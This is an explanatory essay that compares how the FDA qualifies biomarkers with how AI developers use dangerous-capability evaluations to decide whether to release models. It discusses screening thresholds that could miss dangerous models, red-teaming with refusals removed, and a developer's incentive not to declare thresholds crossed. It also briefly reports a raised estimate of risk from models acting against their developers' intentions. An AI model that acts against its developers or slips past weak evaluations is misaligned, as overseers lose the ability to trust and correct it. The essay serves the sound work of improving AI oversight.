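# Matching the evidence behind a test to the stakes of its use: FDA biomarkers and AI evaluations

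## What it means to qualify a biomarker, and where the sliding standard came from

A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a biological process, a disease or a response to treatment. Blood pressure is one example, and blood sugar, which drug companies track when they test diabetes treatments, is another. Patients ultimately care about the health outcomes linked to these numbers rather than the numbers themselves. A person with high blood pressure usually feels fine, and takes pills to avoid a stroke years later. Under the definition in the Biomarkers Consortium's *Framework for Defining Evidentiary Criteria for Biomarker Qualification* (2016), a biomarker is generally not a direct assessment of how someone feels, functions or survives.

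Drug developers use biomarkers because patient outcomes are often slow or expensive to observe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, approved HIV drugs based on immune-cell counts and later on viral load (the amount of virus in the blood). Some of those drugs reached the market as little as 3.5 years after they were first used in humans, according to the FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004). A biomarker that replaces a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive is called a surrogate endpoint. If viral load had been a poor guide to survival, doctors would have prescribed drugs that did little for their patients.

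The FDA requires evidence before it lets anyone rely on a biomarker, and it requires more evidence for some uses than for others. People who test AI models for danger face a similar problem.

### Qualification and the two kinds of validation

Many biomarkers reach the FDA inside one company's application for one drug. The agency accepts or rejects the biomarker for that drug, and the next company may have to argue the case again. Qualification, by contrast, is the FDA's determination that developers can rely on a tool for one stated use in any drug development programme. The "context of use" is a concise statement of that use, covering what the tool is and exactly how, when and for which decision people will use it.

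The FDA qualifies a biomarker, not the method of measuring it, according to the agency's *About Biomarkers and Qualification*. Qualification also does not clear a test for doctors to use on patients. The FDA makes that decision separately, as it noted in its draft guidance on evidence, *Biomarker Qualification* (2018).

A biomarker can fail because the measurement is bad or because it measures the wrong thing, and the FDA wants evidence against both. Analytical validation shows that a test measures what its makers intend, accurately and repeatably. It covers the sample, the machine and the rule for reading the result, since badly stored blood can make a result wrong just as faulty equipment can. Clinical validation shows that the measurement is related to the outcome that matters, closely enough for the stated use.

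Serum creatinine, a waste product in the blood, shows why measuring a biomarker accurately and knowing what it indicates need separate proof. Hospital laboratories measure it every day without much trouble, and drug developers treat changes in it as the standard sign that a drug is injuring the kidneys. Yet the FDA describes those changes as neither highly sensitive nor highly specific for such injury, so even an accurate measurement can miss real damage or raise a false alarm.

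The two kinds of validation also depend on each other. A developer needs a reliable test before choosing a cutoff (the value at which a result counts as positive), and needs the cutoff before finishing the analytical validation, so the process is iterative. How accurate a test must be depends on its use. The Biomarkers Consortium gives the example of an assay with 40% total error, which might be adequate for detecting a drug's effect in one trial but unsuitable for another trial in a population whose natural levels of the biomarker vary much more.

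An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model tasks, such as questions about handling dangerous viruses or a simulated job in which it has a chance to cheat. They score its behaviour and treat the score as a sign of what the model will do, or help people do, once it is in use, which they cannot observe in advance. The score is a stand-in, as blood pressure is, so both validation questions apply. One is whether the same model would get the same score next week, with differently worded tasks or another grader. The other is whether models with reassuring scores turn out to be harmless.

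### The rule: proof in proportion to use, benefit and risk

Under the FDA's central rule, how much evidence a biomarker needs depends on its intended use and on the benefits and risks of relying on it for that use. The FDA may accept weaker evidence when the benefits far outweigh the risks, or when developers have acceptable ways to limit the harm from a wrong result. It expects stronger evidence when the benefits barely outweigh the risks.

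Researchers sometimes use a biomarker only to give each arm of a trial the same share of biomarker-positive patients. This use needs minimal evidence because, the Biomarkers Consortium reasons, if the biomarker turns out to be worthless, researchers have usually lost little more than the price of the assay. A surrogate endpoint needs a high level of evidence because, if it does not predict real benefit, the trial's result is invalid, and either a useless drug goes on sale or patients lose access to one that works.

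The evidence required depends on the balance between the harm from relying on a faulty biomarker and the harm from doing without it. A large enough benefit can therefore lower the standard even when the stakes are very high. The Biomarkers Consortium suggests that the FDA may accept less evidence for a biomarker that selects patients for a trial in a life-threatening disease with no available treatment. Waiting for better evidence in that situation harms the patients.

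The rule requires more evidence when the stakes are higher, but it doesn't specify how much more. The FDA states that it has no set quantitative criteria for how strong the relationship between biomarker and outcome must be. The Biomarkers Consortium settled for broad categories of benefit, risk and evidence, reasoning that nobody yet knows how to calculate how much evidence a given amount of risk requires. Two reasonable reviewers could therefore agree on the rule and still disagree about whether a particular biomarker has enough evidence.

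### From the Critical Path report to the 2018 draft

Accounts of biomarker qualification usually start in March 2004, when the FDA published *Innovation or Stagnation*, better known as the Critical Path report, to explain why a boom in basic biology was producing so few new medicines. A compound entering its first human trials had an estimated 8% chance of reaching the market, down from a historical rate of about 14%. The FDA blamed the decades-old methods developers were using to judge new drugs, and said they needed new tools, including biomarkers. It rejected proposals to simply lower safety standards, because it thought regulators were setting cautious standards when imprecise tools left them uncertain, and better tools would fix that.

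In 2007 the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which reviews most medicines, opened its Biomarker Qualification Program. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* later quoted Janet Woodcock, a former head of the center, on the gap the program was meant to fill in biomarker development: "there's really no one in charge of developing them". If a company pays to prove a biomarker, its competitors can use the result too. But the program opened without clearly setting out how much evidence would be enough, and the FDA conceded in 2018 that this had hampered progress.

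Researchers outside the agency had already worked out much of the sliding standard. The Biomarkers Consortium traces its own approach to Williams and colleagues, who argued in 2006 that qualification depends on whether the added benefit from a biomarker's true results exceeds the added harm from its false ones. The consortium found this useful but not very practical, because harm to society is hard to measure. In 2008, Altar and colleagues published the first "evidence map", which matched types of scientific evidence to levels of risk. The consortium thought the map was too complex and not focused enough on the context of use.

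On 21 August 2015 the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit that develops such tools with companies and regulators, held a symposium in Maryland, co-sponsored by the FDA and a University of Maryland research centre. Participants worked through case studies, some hypothetical, of biomarkers that warn of drug toxicity and biomarkers used for enrichment, which means choosing trial participants who are more likely to have the event or response under study. According to the Biomarkers Consortium, this was the first real exploration of evidence criteria for either type, though the organisers did not set out to produce a framework.

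A draft of the framework circulated before a workshop on 14 and 15 April 2016, which the FDA co-sponsored with the Biomarkers Consortium, a partnership run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH). The final version is dated 20 October 2016.

Accounts differ on who wrote the framework. BioWorld's *FDA, NIH release joint guidance for biomarker qualification* credits only the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. The framework's title page names the Biomarkers Consortium's Evidentiary Standards Writing Group, and the announcement, FNIH's *Framework for Biomarker Evidentiary Criteria Released* (2016), lists as participants both agencies, C-Path, the industry association PhRMA, and companies including Genentech, Merck, Pfizer and Takeda. So it was a joint product of the regulator and the firms it regulates. It was never an FDA rule, though the group hoped it would help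 the agency write guidance later.

C-Path's *Evidentiary Considerations for Biomarker Qualification* describes the institute's members as "instrumental in drafting" the framework. That is the institute's own account, but other records fit it. The framework's section on validating assays draws on a working group that formed after the 2015 symposium, and C-Path led that group. C-Path was still only one of several contributors, and its contribution is clearest on the analytical side.

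The 21st Century Cures Act became law on 13 December 2016, a week after FNIH's announcement, and gave qualification a basis in statute. A developer now submits a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then a full package of evidence, and the FDA can reject the project at each step. The Act also required the agency to issue guidance on the standards of evidence.

The FDA published its draft of that guidance in December 2018 and said the 2016 framework had "greatly facilitated" the work. Both documents cover the need for the biomarker, then the context of use, then benefits and risks. The draft also repeats, almost word for word, the framework's example of a safety biomarker whose false alarm ends the development of a promising drug. The FDA kept the framework's principle but left out the parts that came closest to specifying how much evidence an applicant needed. These were the consortium's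 table describing what "high" and "minimal" evidence might look like for each kind of proof, and its grid for comparing a biomarker's current evidence with the level required.

### A draft eight years on

The 2018 guidance is still a draft. In August 2026 the FDA's web page for *Biomarker Qualification* carried the label "Not for implementation". FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final or revised version among the drug guidances issued between January and 20 October 2026. A revised draft does not seem to have been close, either. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), the drug center's programme for the year, did not include one, and the four topics added in July were unrelated to qualification, as Eglovitch reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026). When the FDA announced the draft, it had expected to revise it and to satisfy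 the Cures Act with the revision.

The FDA's guidance on what applicants must prove is still a draft. That matters less than it may seem to, since even final FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, and a developer may take another route that satisfies the law. It is more telling that applicants have had final guidance on how to apply, *Qualification process for drug development tools*, since November 2020.

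The FDA had qualified 11 biomarkers by the spring of 2026, and none between 2018 and November 2025. Michael Montalto is a former chief scientific officer of PathAI, a company that spent more than five years getting a liver-biopsy biomarker qualified. He told a meeting in February 2026 that part of the delay came from "not really understanding what the agency would accept for validation", AgencyIQ reported. The advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research makes the same complaint in *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), and wants Congress to write a tiered, risk-based system into law. Many members of its working group are employees of drug companies, which would gain from a quicker route, so its complaint should be treated with some caution. Slow reviews and thin staffing also held the programme back. But even these critics want the sliding standard spelled out, and do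 not ask for a single fixed standard in its place.

C-Path remains involved. It helped win qualification for a panel of kidney-injury biomarkers in 2018, and a pilot project that the FDA announced in May 2026 will build on the institute's kidney data.

AI developers also rely on tests for several purposes, and an error would have worse consequences in some than in others. They may use an evaluation to screen for models that need a closer look, or to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. Should an evaluation have to pass a stricter validation for deployment decisions than for screening, and could the evaluations now in use pass it?

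## Stating which decision the test will inform

Both questions depend on what an evaluation is for. The FDA requires applicants to state a biomarker's purpose in writing, as its "context of use", before it judges their evidence.

Section 507(e)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines context of use as "the circumstances under which the drug development tool is to be used", whether by a company developing a drug or by the officials reviewing it. In its 2018 draft guidance, the FDA divides this into the biomarker's category and its proposed use, and it wants a single context of use for each qualification effort. In the agency's sense, using a biomarker implies making a decision based on the measurement, so recording a number without acting on it does not count.

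The category, one of seven, determines what kind of claim the applicant is making. A diagnostic biomarker shows whether someone has a disease, a monitoring biomarker tracks the disease over time, and a susceptibility biomarker shows who is at risk of getting it. A prognostic biomarker indicates how the disease is likely to progress, and a predictive biomarker identifies people likely to respond to a particular treatment. Response biomarkers, which include surrogate endpoints, show that a treatment has had a biological effect, and safety biomarkers show that a treatment is causing harm.

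One measurement can fall into several categories. Doctors use blood pressure to diagnose hypertension, researchers use it to see whether a hypertension drug works, and a company testing a drug for another condition may use it to watch for side effects. Each use depends on a different claim, and evidence for one claim may provide little support for the others.

For the proposed use, the FDA asks for four details where they apply:

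- the purpose, such as choosing participants for an Alzheimer's trial or checking whether a drug injures the liver
- the stage of development, which could be anything from animal safety studies to a late clinical trial
- the population or model system, for example healthy adults, patients with a lung disease, rats or cells in a dish
- the drug's mechanism of action, if the biomarker only works for drugs that act on a related biological pathway

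### Two statements for one kidney protein

Suppose a company has found a protein that leaks into urine when the kidney's tubules are damaged. (The example is invented.) A bad context-of-use statement would be:

> The protein is a safety biomarker for kidney injury, for use in drug development.

A good one would be:

> This safety biomarker is measured in urine and is for use alongside serum creatinine in phase 1 trials in healthy adults. Researchers will use it to decide whether to stop raising the dose of a drug that has injured the kidney tubules in animals. A normal result does not override a rise in creatinine.

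The bad statement gets the category right but leaves out almost everything else. It doesn't identify whose urine the company will test. Someone with diabetic kidney disease may have a high level of the protein before taking any drug, so a cutoff that works in healthy volunteers could flag half the patients in a later trial. The statement also doesn't specify the kind of injury. A drug that damages the kidney's filters but not the tubules might barely change the protein's level.

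Most seriously, the bad statement leaves out what anyone will do with the result. It would let a company stop measuring creatinine because the new protein looked normal, or even keep raising the dose after creatinine had gone up. The good statement rules out both, mostly through the word "alongside". The FDA treats using a new biomarker together with existing safety monitoring as one way to limit the harm if the biomarker fails. A developer who wants credit for that precaution has to write it into the proposed use.

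### Why a broader claim needs more evidence

Since any company can rely on a qualified biomarker, the evidence has to cover the hardest case the wording allows. For the good statement, the company seeking qualification needs to show that the protein rises in healthy adults when a drug injures their tubules, and stays level when nothing is wrong. For the bad statement, it would need to show this in sick patients too, over months as well as days, and for every type of kidney injury. It would also have to justify the riskiest decision anyone could make under the statement, which is probably relying on the protein alone.

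A vague use also makes the test hard to finish, because an applicant who hasn't chosen a decision has no basis for choosing a cutoff or a range of cutoffs. The FDA expects the cutoff to reflect the decision, since some decisions call for a cutoff that misses very little and others for one that raises few false alarms. For enrichment, the FDA suggests that an applicant might do better to describe a range of cutoffs, because a stricter cutoff gives the trial more statistical power but leaves fewer patients to recruit.

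A biomarker that the FDA has qualified only for phase 1 trials in healthy adults is of little help to a company running a large trial in patients, and qualifying it for a wider use requires more evidence. The FDA still recommends starting with a narrow use, because applicants often lack the data for the use they want.

### What developers use AI evaluations for

AI developers use evaluations for at least four purposes: tracking progress, flagging a model for closer study, triggering safeguards and supporting a release. The same set of biology questions could serve all four, so a developer that reports only that it "ran a biology evaluation" leaves out which decision the results will inform, much as the bad kidney statement does.

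Tracking progress is the least demanding use of a test. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an internal model it called Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. Someone plotting a trend can tolerate that disagreement and wait for the next model, but deciding whether AI research is about to speed up sharply requires knowing which result to believe.

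Evaluations can also trigger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stricter protections, called ASL-3, against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did this as a precaution, because scores had risen so far that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, although its tests had not shown that the model could.

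An evaluation can also support a release by showing that a new model adds no danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests it ran before release, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Because this conclusion compares two models, it is no more reassuring than the assessment of the stronger one.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

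Flagging a model for closer study is the use that causes the most trouble, because of what happens to the models that testers don't flag. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, illustrates the problem. OpenAI published this second version, which seems to be the latest, on 15 April 2025. In May 2026, the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and it applied the framework to its Astra model that August, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

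The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI is looking for abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development.

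Testers can't directly observe whether a model has crossed such a threshold. OpenAI therefore begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability. For biological weapons, experts have written tests that cover five stages of creating a threat, including troubleshooting laboratory work. Each scalable evaluation has a cutoff score, as a biomarker does. OpenAI calls this cutoff an "indicative threshold" and chooses it beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

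The testers try to estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. They use the model's strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities after its release.

OpenAI's other kind of evaluation is the "deep dive", which is slower and relies more on people. Specialists may try to get dangerous help from the model (red-teaming), or outside groups may run laboratory studies. Deep dives are meant to provide further evidence on whether the results of the scalable evaluations are correct.

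Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action".

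The scalable evaluations seem to serve as a screening test, sorting models by whether they need a closer look, but they can also settle whether a model gets added safeguards. A model with low scores skips both the closer look and the safeguards. The two results therefore have different contexts of use. A positive result leads to more study, where specialists can find out if it was wrong. A negative result can support a release with no later check to catch a mistake, so OpenAI needs evidence good enough for a deployment decision, at least for that result.

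OpenAI's advisory group "may" stop at a negative result but doesn't have to. It is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company needs scalable evaluations because it releases models too often to study each one in depth, and it plans to check those evaluations with periodic deep dives. That is a reasonable way to validate a screening test, but it would be more reassuring if the deep dives included models that had scored low, because specialists who study only high-scoring models will never find the ones that the automated tests missed.

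### Anthropic's two stages and what replaced them

Anthropic used to test models in two formal stages, set out in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The first was a preliminary assessment, in which testers checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through full testing, not whether it was dangerous. A model met that description if it improved on automated tests in risky subjects by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would bring, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar enhancements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, could also order full testing at their discretion. Otherwise the model needed no more tests.

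A comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to make its case on four points:

- It had identified the likeliest and most serious routes to harm.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and the low scores were not the fault of the tests.
- Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get useful results from the model, even without its safety training.
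- It had made an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the capability threshold.

Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's, let a model skip full testing after a simpler first stage, but the first stage had to support a narrower claim. Anthropic had to show that a new model was not much more capable than one it had already tested thoroughly, whereas OpenAI has to show that its indicative thresholds are in the right place. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one to get full testing, not just the last release, a run of small improvements would eventually trigger a new assessment. The policy's weak point was how it measured those improvements. Anthropic acknowledged that tracking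 progress in units of compute was an open research question, and a model could presumably gain one dangerous skill without improving much overall.

Anthropic dropped both stages when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. This condition resembles the old preliminary question, but without the fourfold figure.

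A Risk Report now considers evaluations alongside the company's safeguards, security and monitoring to reach an overall judgement, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. In February the first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from automated research as very low and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of events outside the planned evaluations. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

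There were good reasons for moving away from fixed tests. By October 2024, Anthropic had stopped naming its evaluations in advance because preset tests could miss new risks and the best ones changed too often. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out its existing threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff because most of the relevant tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to be informative.

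Another reason was financial. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic argued this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. They welcome the Risk Reports on balance but point out that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

The new arrangement makes a single weak test less likely to decide a release. But outsiders can no longer tell beforehand which result would change Anthropic's decision, and the company writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The FDA relies on judgement too, but its applicants commit to a use first, so reviewers know what the evidence has to support. Anthropic's evaluations have no such fixed use, so it is very hard to decide whether they are good enough.

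The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. thezvi expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously risky model even if it hasn't crossed the threshold. Both may be sensible in a given case, but anyone writing a context of use for an AI evaluation should record which version of the threshold it refers to.

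### A context of use for one AI evaluation

The FDA's headings carry over to AI with little change.

| What the FDA asks for | What an AI developer would state |
|---|---|
| Biomarker category | Whether the evaluation measures what a model can do or what it tends to do |
| Purpose | The decision, who makes it, and what follows from each result |
| Stage of development | Whether testing happens during training, before internal use or before public release |
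| Population | The exact version of the model, and the users it is meant to be safe with |
| Mechanism of action | The route by which the model could cause harm |

Before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed whether the model could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of this conclusion depended on red-teaming. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A handful of experts might be plenty for deciding what to study next. Anthropic was using their work to support a release, and a context of use for the red-teaming could have made that plain:

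> In this capability evaluation, specialists try to use Claude Mythos 5.1 to plan a novel chemical or biological weapon before the model is publicly released. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer will use the results, together with automated tests, to decide whether to release the model through the company's own services with its existing safeguards. The specialists work with the release version, with refusals removed, and represent a well-funded team that lacks a world-leading expert. A positive result means the model could take that expert's place, and Anthropic will hold the release until the model has stronger safeguards. A negative result supports release on these terms only. It does not apply to help for novices, known weapons, publishing the model's weights or later versions of the model.

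## Weighing what happens if the test is wrong

The context of use for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out what Anthropic would do after each result. How much evidence the red-teaming needs also depends on how much harm a wrong result would cause. Once an applicant has defined a use, the FDA expects them to describe the benefits of relying on the biomarker, what could go wrong, and how to limit the harm.

### The FDA's four questions

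In its 2018 draft guidance, the FDA asks four things about a biomarker in its proposed use:

1. Could it add value to drug development?
2. Which other tools already do the job, and what would this one add?
3. What is likely to happen if it turns out to be unsuitable?
4. What else could limit the harm if people rely on it and it fails?

A biomarker can benefit people in a trial, who might stop taking a toxic drug sooner. It can also benefit drug development, since a trial that enrols the right patients may need fewer of them.

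The FDA's main example of what can go wrong involves a safety biomarker meant to give early warning of toxicity. If the biomarker misses the toxicity, researchers keep dosing participants, who may have serious reactions. If it signals toxicity where there is none, the company may abandon a promising drug, and society loses the drug's potential benefits. For the invented kidney protein, a miss could leave a healthy volunteer with damaged tubules, while a false alarm could end work on a drug that doesn't harm the kidneys.

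A trial's records include injured volunteers, but when a false alarm leads a company to drop a drug, nobody records the patients who would have done well on it. This makes false alarms easy to underrate, although the company does notice the money it lost.

The precaution in the good kidney statement is to use the biomarker alongside existing tests. Under the fourth question, the FDA counts this as a partial remedy for both risks. The remedy is different for other uses. For example, if an enrichment biomarker fails to pick out patients whose disease is progressing quickly, the trial may have too few events to give a clear answer. Researchers can guard against that by checking the data partway through and recalculating how many participants they need.

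When a positive result is good news, the harms of false positives and false negatives are reversed. The Biomarkers Consortium gives the example of a response biomarker, which shows whether a drug is having an effect. A false negative can end the development of a useful drug. A false positive keeps patients on a drug that isn't working, exposes them to its side effects and may keep them from a treatment that does work. An AI safety test is more like a safety biomarker, because a positive result indicates danger and a false negative leaves the danger undetected.

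### From one principle to three grades

In 2006, Williams and colleagues set the condition that a biomarker's true results must do more good than its false ones do harm, with both measured against what would have happened without the biomarker. Detecting an injury would count as a benefit of the kidney protein if creatinine would have missed the injury or caught it too late, but not if creatinine would have caught it just as early. Likewise, only the false alarms the protein adds would count as harm.

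Applying this condition to a real biomarker is difficult. Someone would have to estimate how many kidney injuries the protein would detect and how many good drugs would be abandoned because of it, then compare the harm of kidney damage with the harm of losing a good drug. Better data would improve the estimates, but the comparison also requires a judgement about how much each harm matters. The Biomarkers Consortium found the approach impractical because of difficulties like these.

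According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010), a report from an independent US advisory body, some people in industry also worried about the misuse of cost–benefit analysis and did not want it in biomarker qualification at all. The report's committee left cost-effectiveness out of its own process and noted that the FDA does not consider cost when it approves drugs. The FDA's practice is a weaker objection to Williams and colleagues than it looks, because their "costs" included injured patients as well as money.

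The 2016 framework kept their principle and replaced the calculation with three broad grades.

| Balance of benefit and risk | Example of use | What happens if the biomarker fails | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Spreading biomarker-positive patients evenly across the arms of a trial | The researchers waste the cost of the assay | Minimal |
| Intermediate | Enrichment | The trial may fail | Moderate |
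| Intermediate | A safety marker added to the usual ones | The usual tests may still catch the injury | Moderate |
| Challenging | A surrogate endpoint | Regulators may approve a useless drug or reject a good one | High |
| Challenging | A safety marker that replaces the current standard | Researchers may miss an injury with no other test to reveal it | High |

The table gives examples, and a use may belong in a different grade from the one shown. Using a biomarker to balance the arms of a trial is usually harmless. But if the trial is testing whether a drug works in biomarker-positive patients, a bad biomarker can make the result impossible to interpret or lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Enrichment can waste a trial, and it can also harm patients if it steers them away from standard care that would have helped them. The consortium therefore wants applicants to consider whether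 a bad biomarker could make the trial's result impossible to interpret, harm the participants, or harm the public if the FDA bases a decision on it.

### Why an added test needs less proof

The amount of evidence the Biomarkers Consortium expects for a safety marker depends on how a company proposes to use it. The Consortium expects the least if the marker will be used with existing tests, more if it will replace them, and the most if it will detect an injury that no existing test can find.

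If researchers stop raising the dose whenever either the kidney protein or creatinine is abnormal, the protein can only add warnings. When it misses an injury, volunteers still have the protection of creatinine. A company that drops creatinine gives up that protection, so it needs evidence that the protein catches at least as much. When no other test detects an injury, researchers have nothing to check the new marker against during the trial, and a miss could go unnoticed until a participant falls ill.

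A second test that can halt a trial protects well against misses, but it will sometimes halt the trial for no reason, which can make false alarms more common.

It also matters whether the new test can overrule the old one, and the consortium's examples are less clear on this than they should be. In one, researchers measure a hypothetical blood protein together with amylase and lipase, two established signs of pancreatic injury, and only when animal studies have shown that the injury can be monitored and reversed. Although the protein seems only to supplement the established tests, the results could also "enable" researchers to go ahead with a higher dose. If a normal protein result leads them to give a dose they would otherwise have avoided, the volunteers are relying on the new protein alone for that step.

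In another example, researchers measure a second marker only after ALT, a standard liver test, has risen, to help decide whether the drug or an existing liver disease is responsible. The second marker could keep them from dropping a good drug over a false alarm, but a wrong result could lead them to blame the existing disease for damage the drug is causing. An applicant who wants the lower standard should therefore have to show that the new result can't cancel a warning from the old test, rather than just say that the new test is "used together with" the old one.

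OpenAI's scalable evaluations are an added test when a deep dive follows them, but they are the only test when the company's advisory group sees a low score and stops there.

### Higher stakes do not always mean stricter proof

People often shorten the FDA's rule to "the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence you need", which is true only if the benefit and the available precautions stay the same. Mattes, who worked at an FDA research centre, and Goodsaid, who had helped design the agency's pilot process for qualification, write in *Regulatory landscapes for biomarkers and diagnostic tests* (2018) that the short version "goes without saying".

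The Biomarkers Consortium describes patients with a poor prognosis whose dose of an experimental drug is too low to help them. A marker that warned of toxicity in time might let doctors raise the dose. Without the marker, these patients will not get effective treatment, so the "cost of doing nothing" is high. The consortium thinks even a high risk of harm from a failed marker may be acceptable in such a case, especially if doctors can reverse the toxicity once they find it. A healthy volunteer in a phase 1 trial, by contrast, gets no benefit from the drug to offset an injury that the marker misses. The dying patient arguably has more at stake but also has more reason to accept an uncertain test.

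Elsewhere in the same framework, the consortium also gives a reason for the opposite ranking, with lower standards of evidence for healthy volunteers and high ones for broad groups of seriously ill patients. Sick people differ from one another in more ways, and their illnesses may disturb the marker, so it takes more data to learn how the test behaves in them. Both points are right, but this one is about how hard it is to find out whether a test works, and the earlier one is about how much doubt people should tolerate while they don't know. The framework does not explain how to combine them, so a reviewer dealing with very sick patients could use it to justify requiring either more evidence or less.

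*A unified classification approach rating clinical utility of protein biomarkers* notes that a marker for screening millions of people may need several replicated studies, but that such strong evidence might be unattainable for a rare disease. Applying one standard to both would then leave patients with rare diseases without markers indefinitely.

The flexibility makes it hard for applicants to tell a reasoned exception from an arbitrary one. Duke-Margolis, a health-policy institute at Duke University, consulted regulators for its *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026). They cautioned that reviews that seem inconsistent to companies may reflect differences in disease, use or level of risk. That may well be so, but a company would need to see the FDA's reasoning in both cases to check.

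### The heartbeat trial

A judgement about benefit can be badly wrong, as cardiologists learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats, called ventricular premature beats, were unusually likely to die suddenly. The FDA approved drugs including encainide and flecainide because they suppressed these beats, without evidence that patients lived longer. More than 200,000 people eventually took such drugs each year, according to the Institute of Medicine.

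Many researchers were so sure the drugs saved lives that they thought giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. Investigators first ran a pilot study to find out whether a placebo-controlled trial would be safe enough to attempt.

Enrolment in the full trial began in June 1987. Veeva's registry entry, *cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial cast*, records that 27 centres planned to randomise 4,400 patients, and that neither the patients nor their doctors would know who was getting a drug. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

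Before assigning patients to groups, the investigators tried each one on the drugs and used portable heart monitors to see whether the extra beats subsided. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients. The beats subsided in 1,727 of them, or 75%, and only those patients went on to receive either an active drug or a placebo. The investigators therefore tested the surrogate under the most favorable conditions, since everyone in the comparison had already responded to one of the drugs as doctors wanted.

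The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%). Of the 725 taking a placebo, 22 died (3.0%). That is roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The estimate is imprecise, but even at the low end of its range, the death rate on the drugs was 1.6 times the rate on placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but together these numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

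The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, in a second phase called CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol for this phase to look for patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped CAST-II in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

CAST discredited the suppression of extra heartbeats as a surrogate endpoint, though the beats remained a sign of risk in heart-attack survivors. The statistician Thomas Fleming explained the difference at a 2010 meeting summarised in the National Academies' *FDA Perspectives*. A biomarker only has to be correlated with the outcome to indicate a patient's risk, but it can serve as a surrogate only if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's full effect on the patient.

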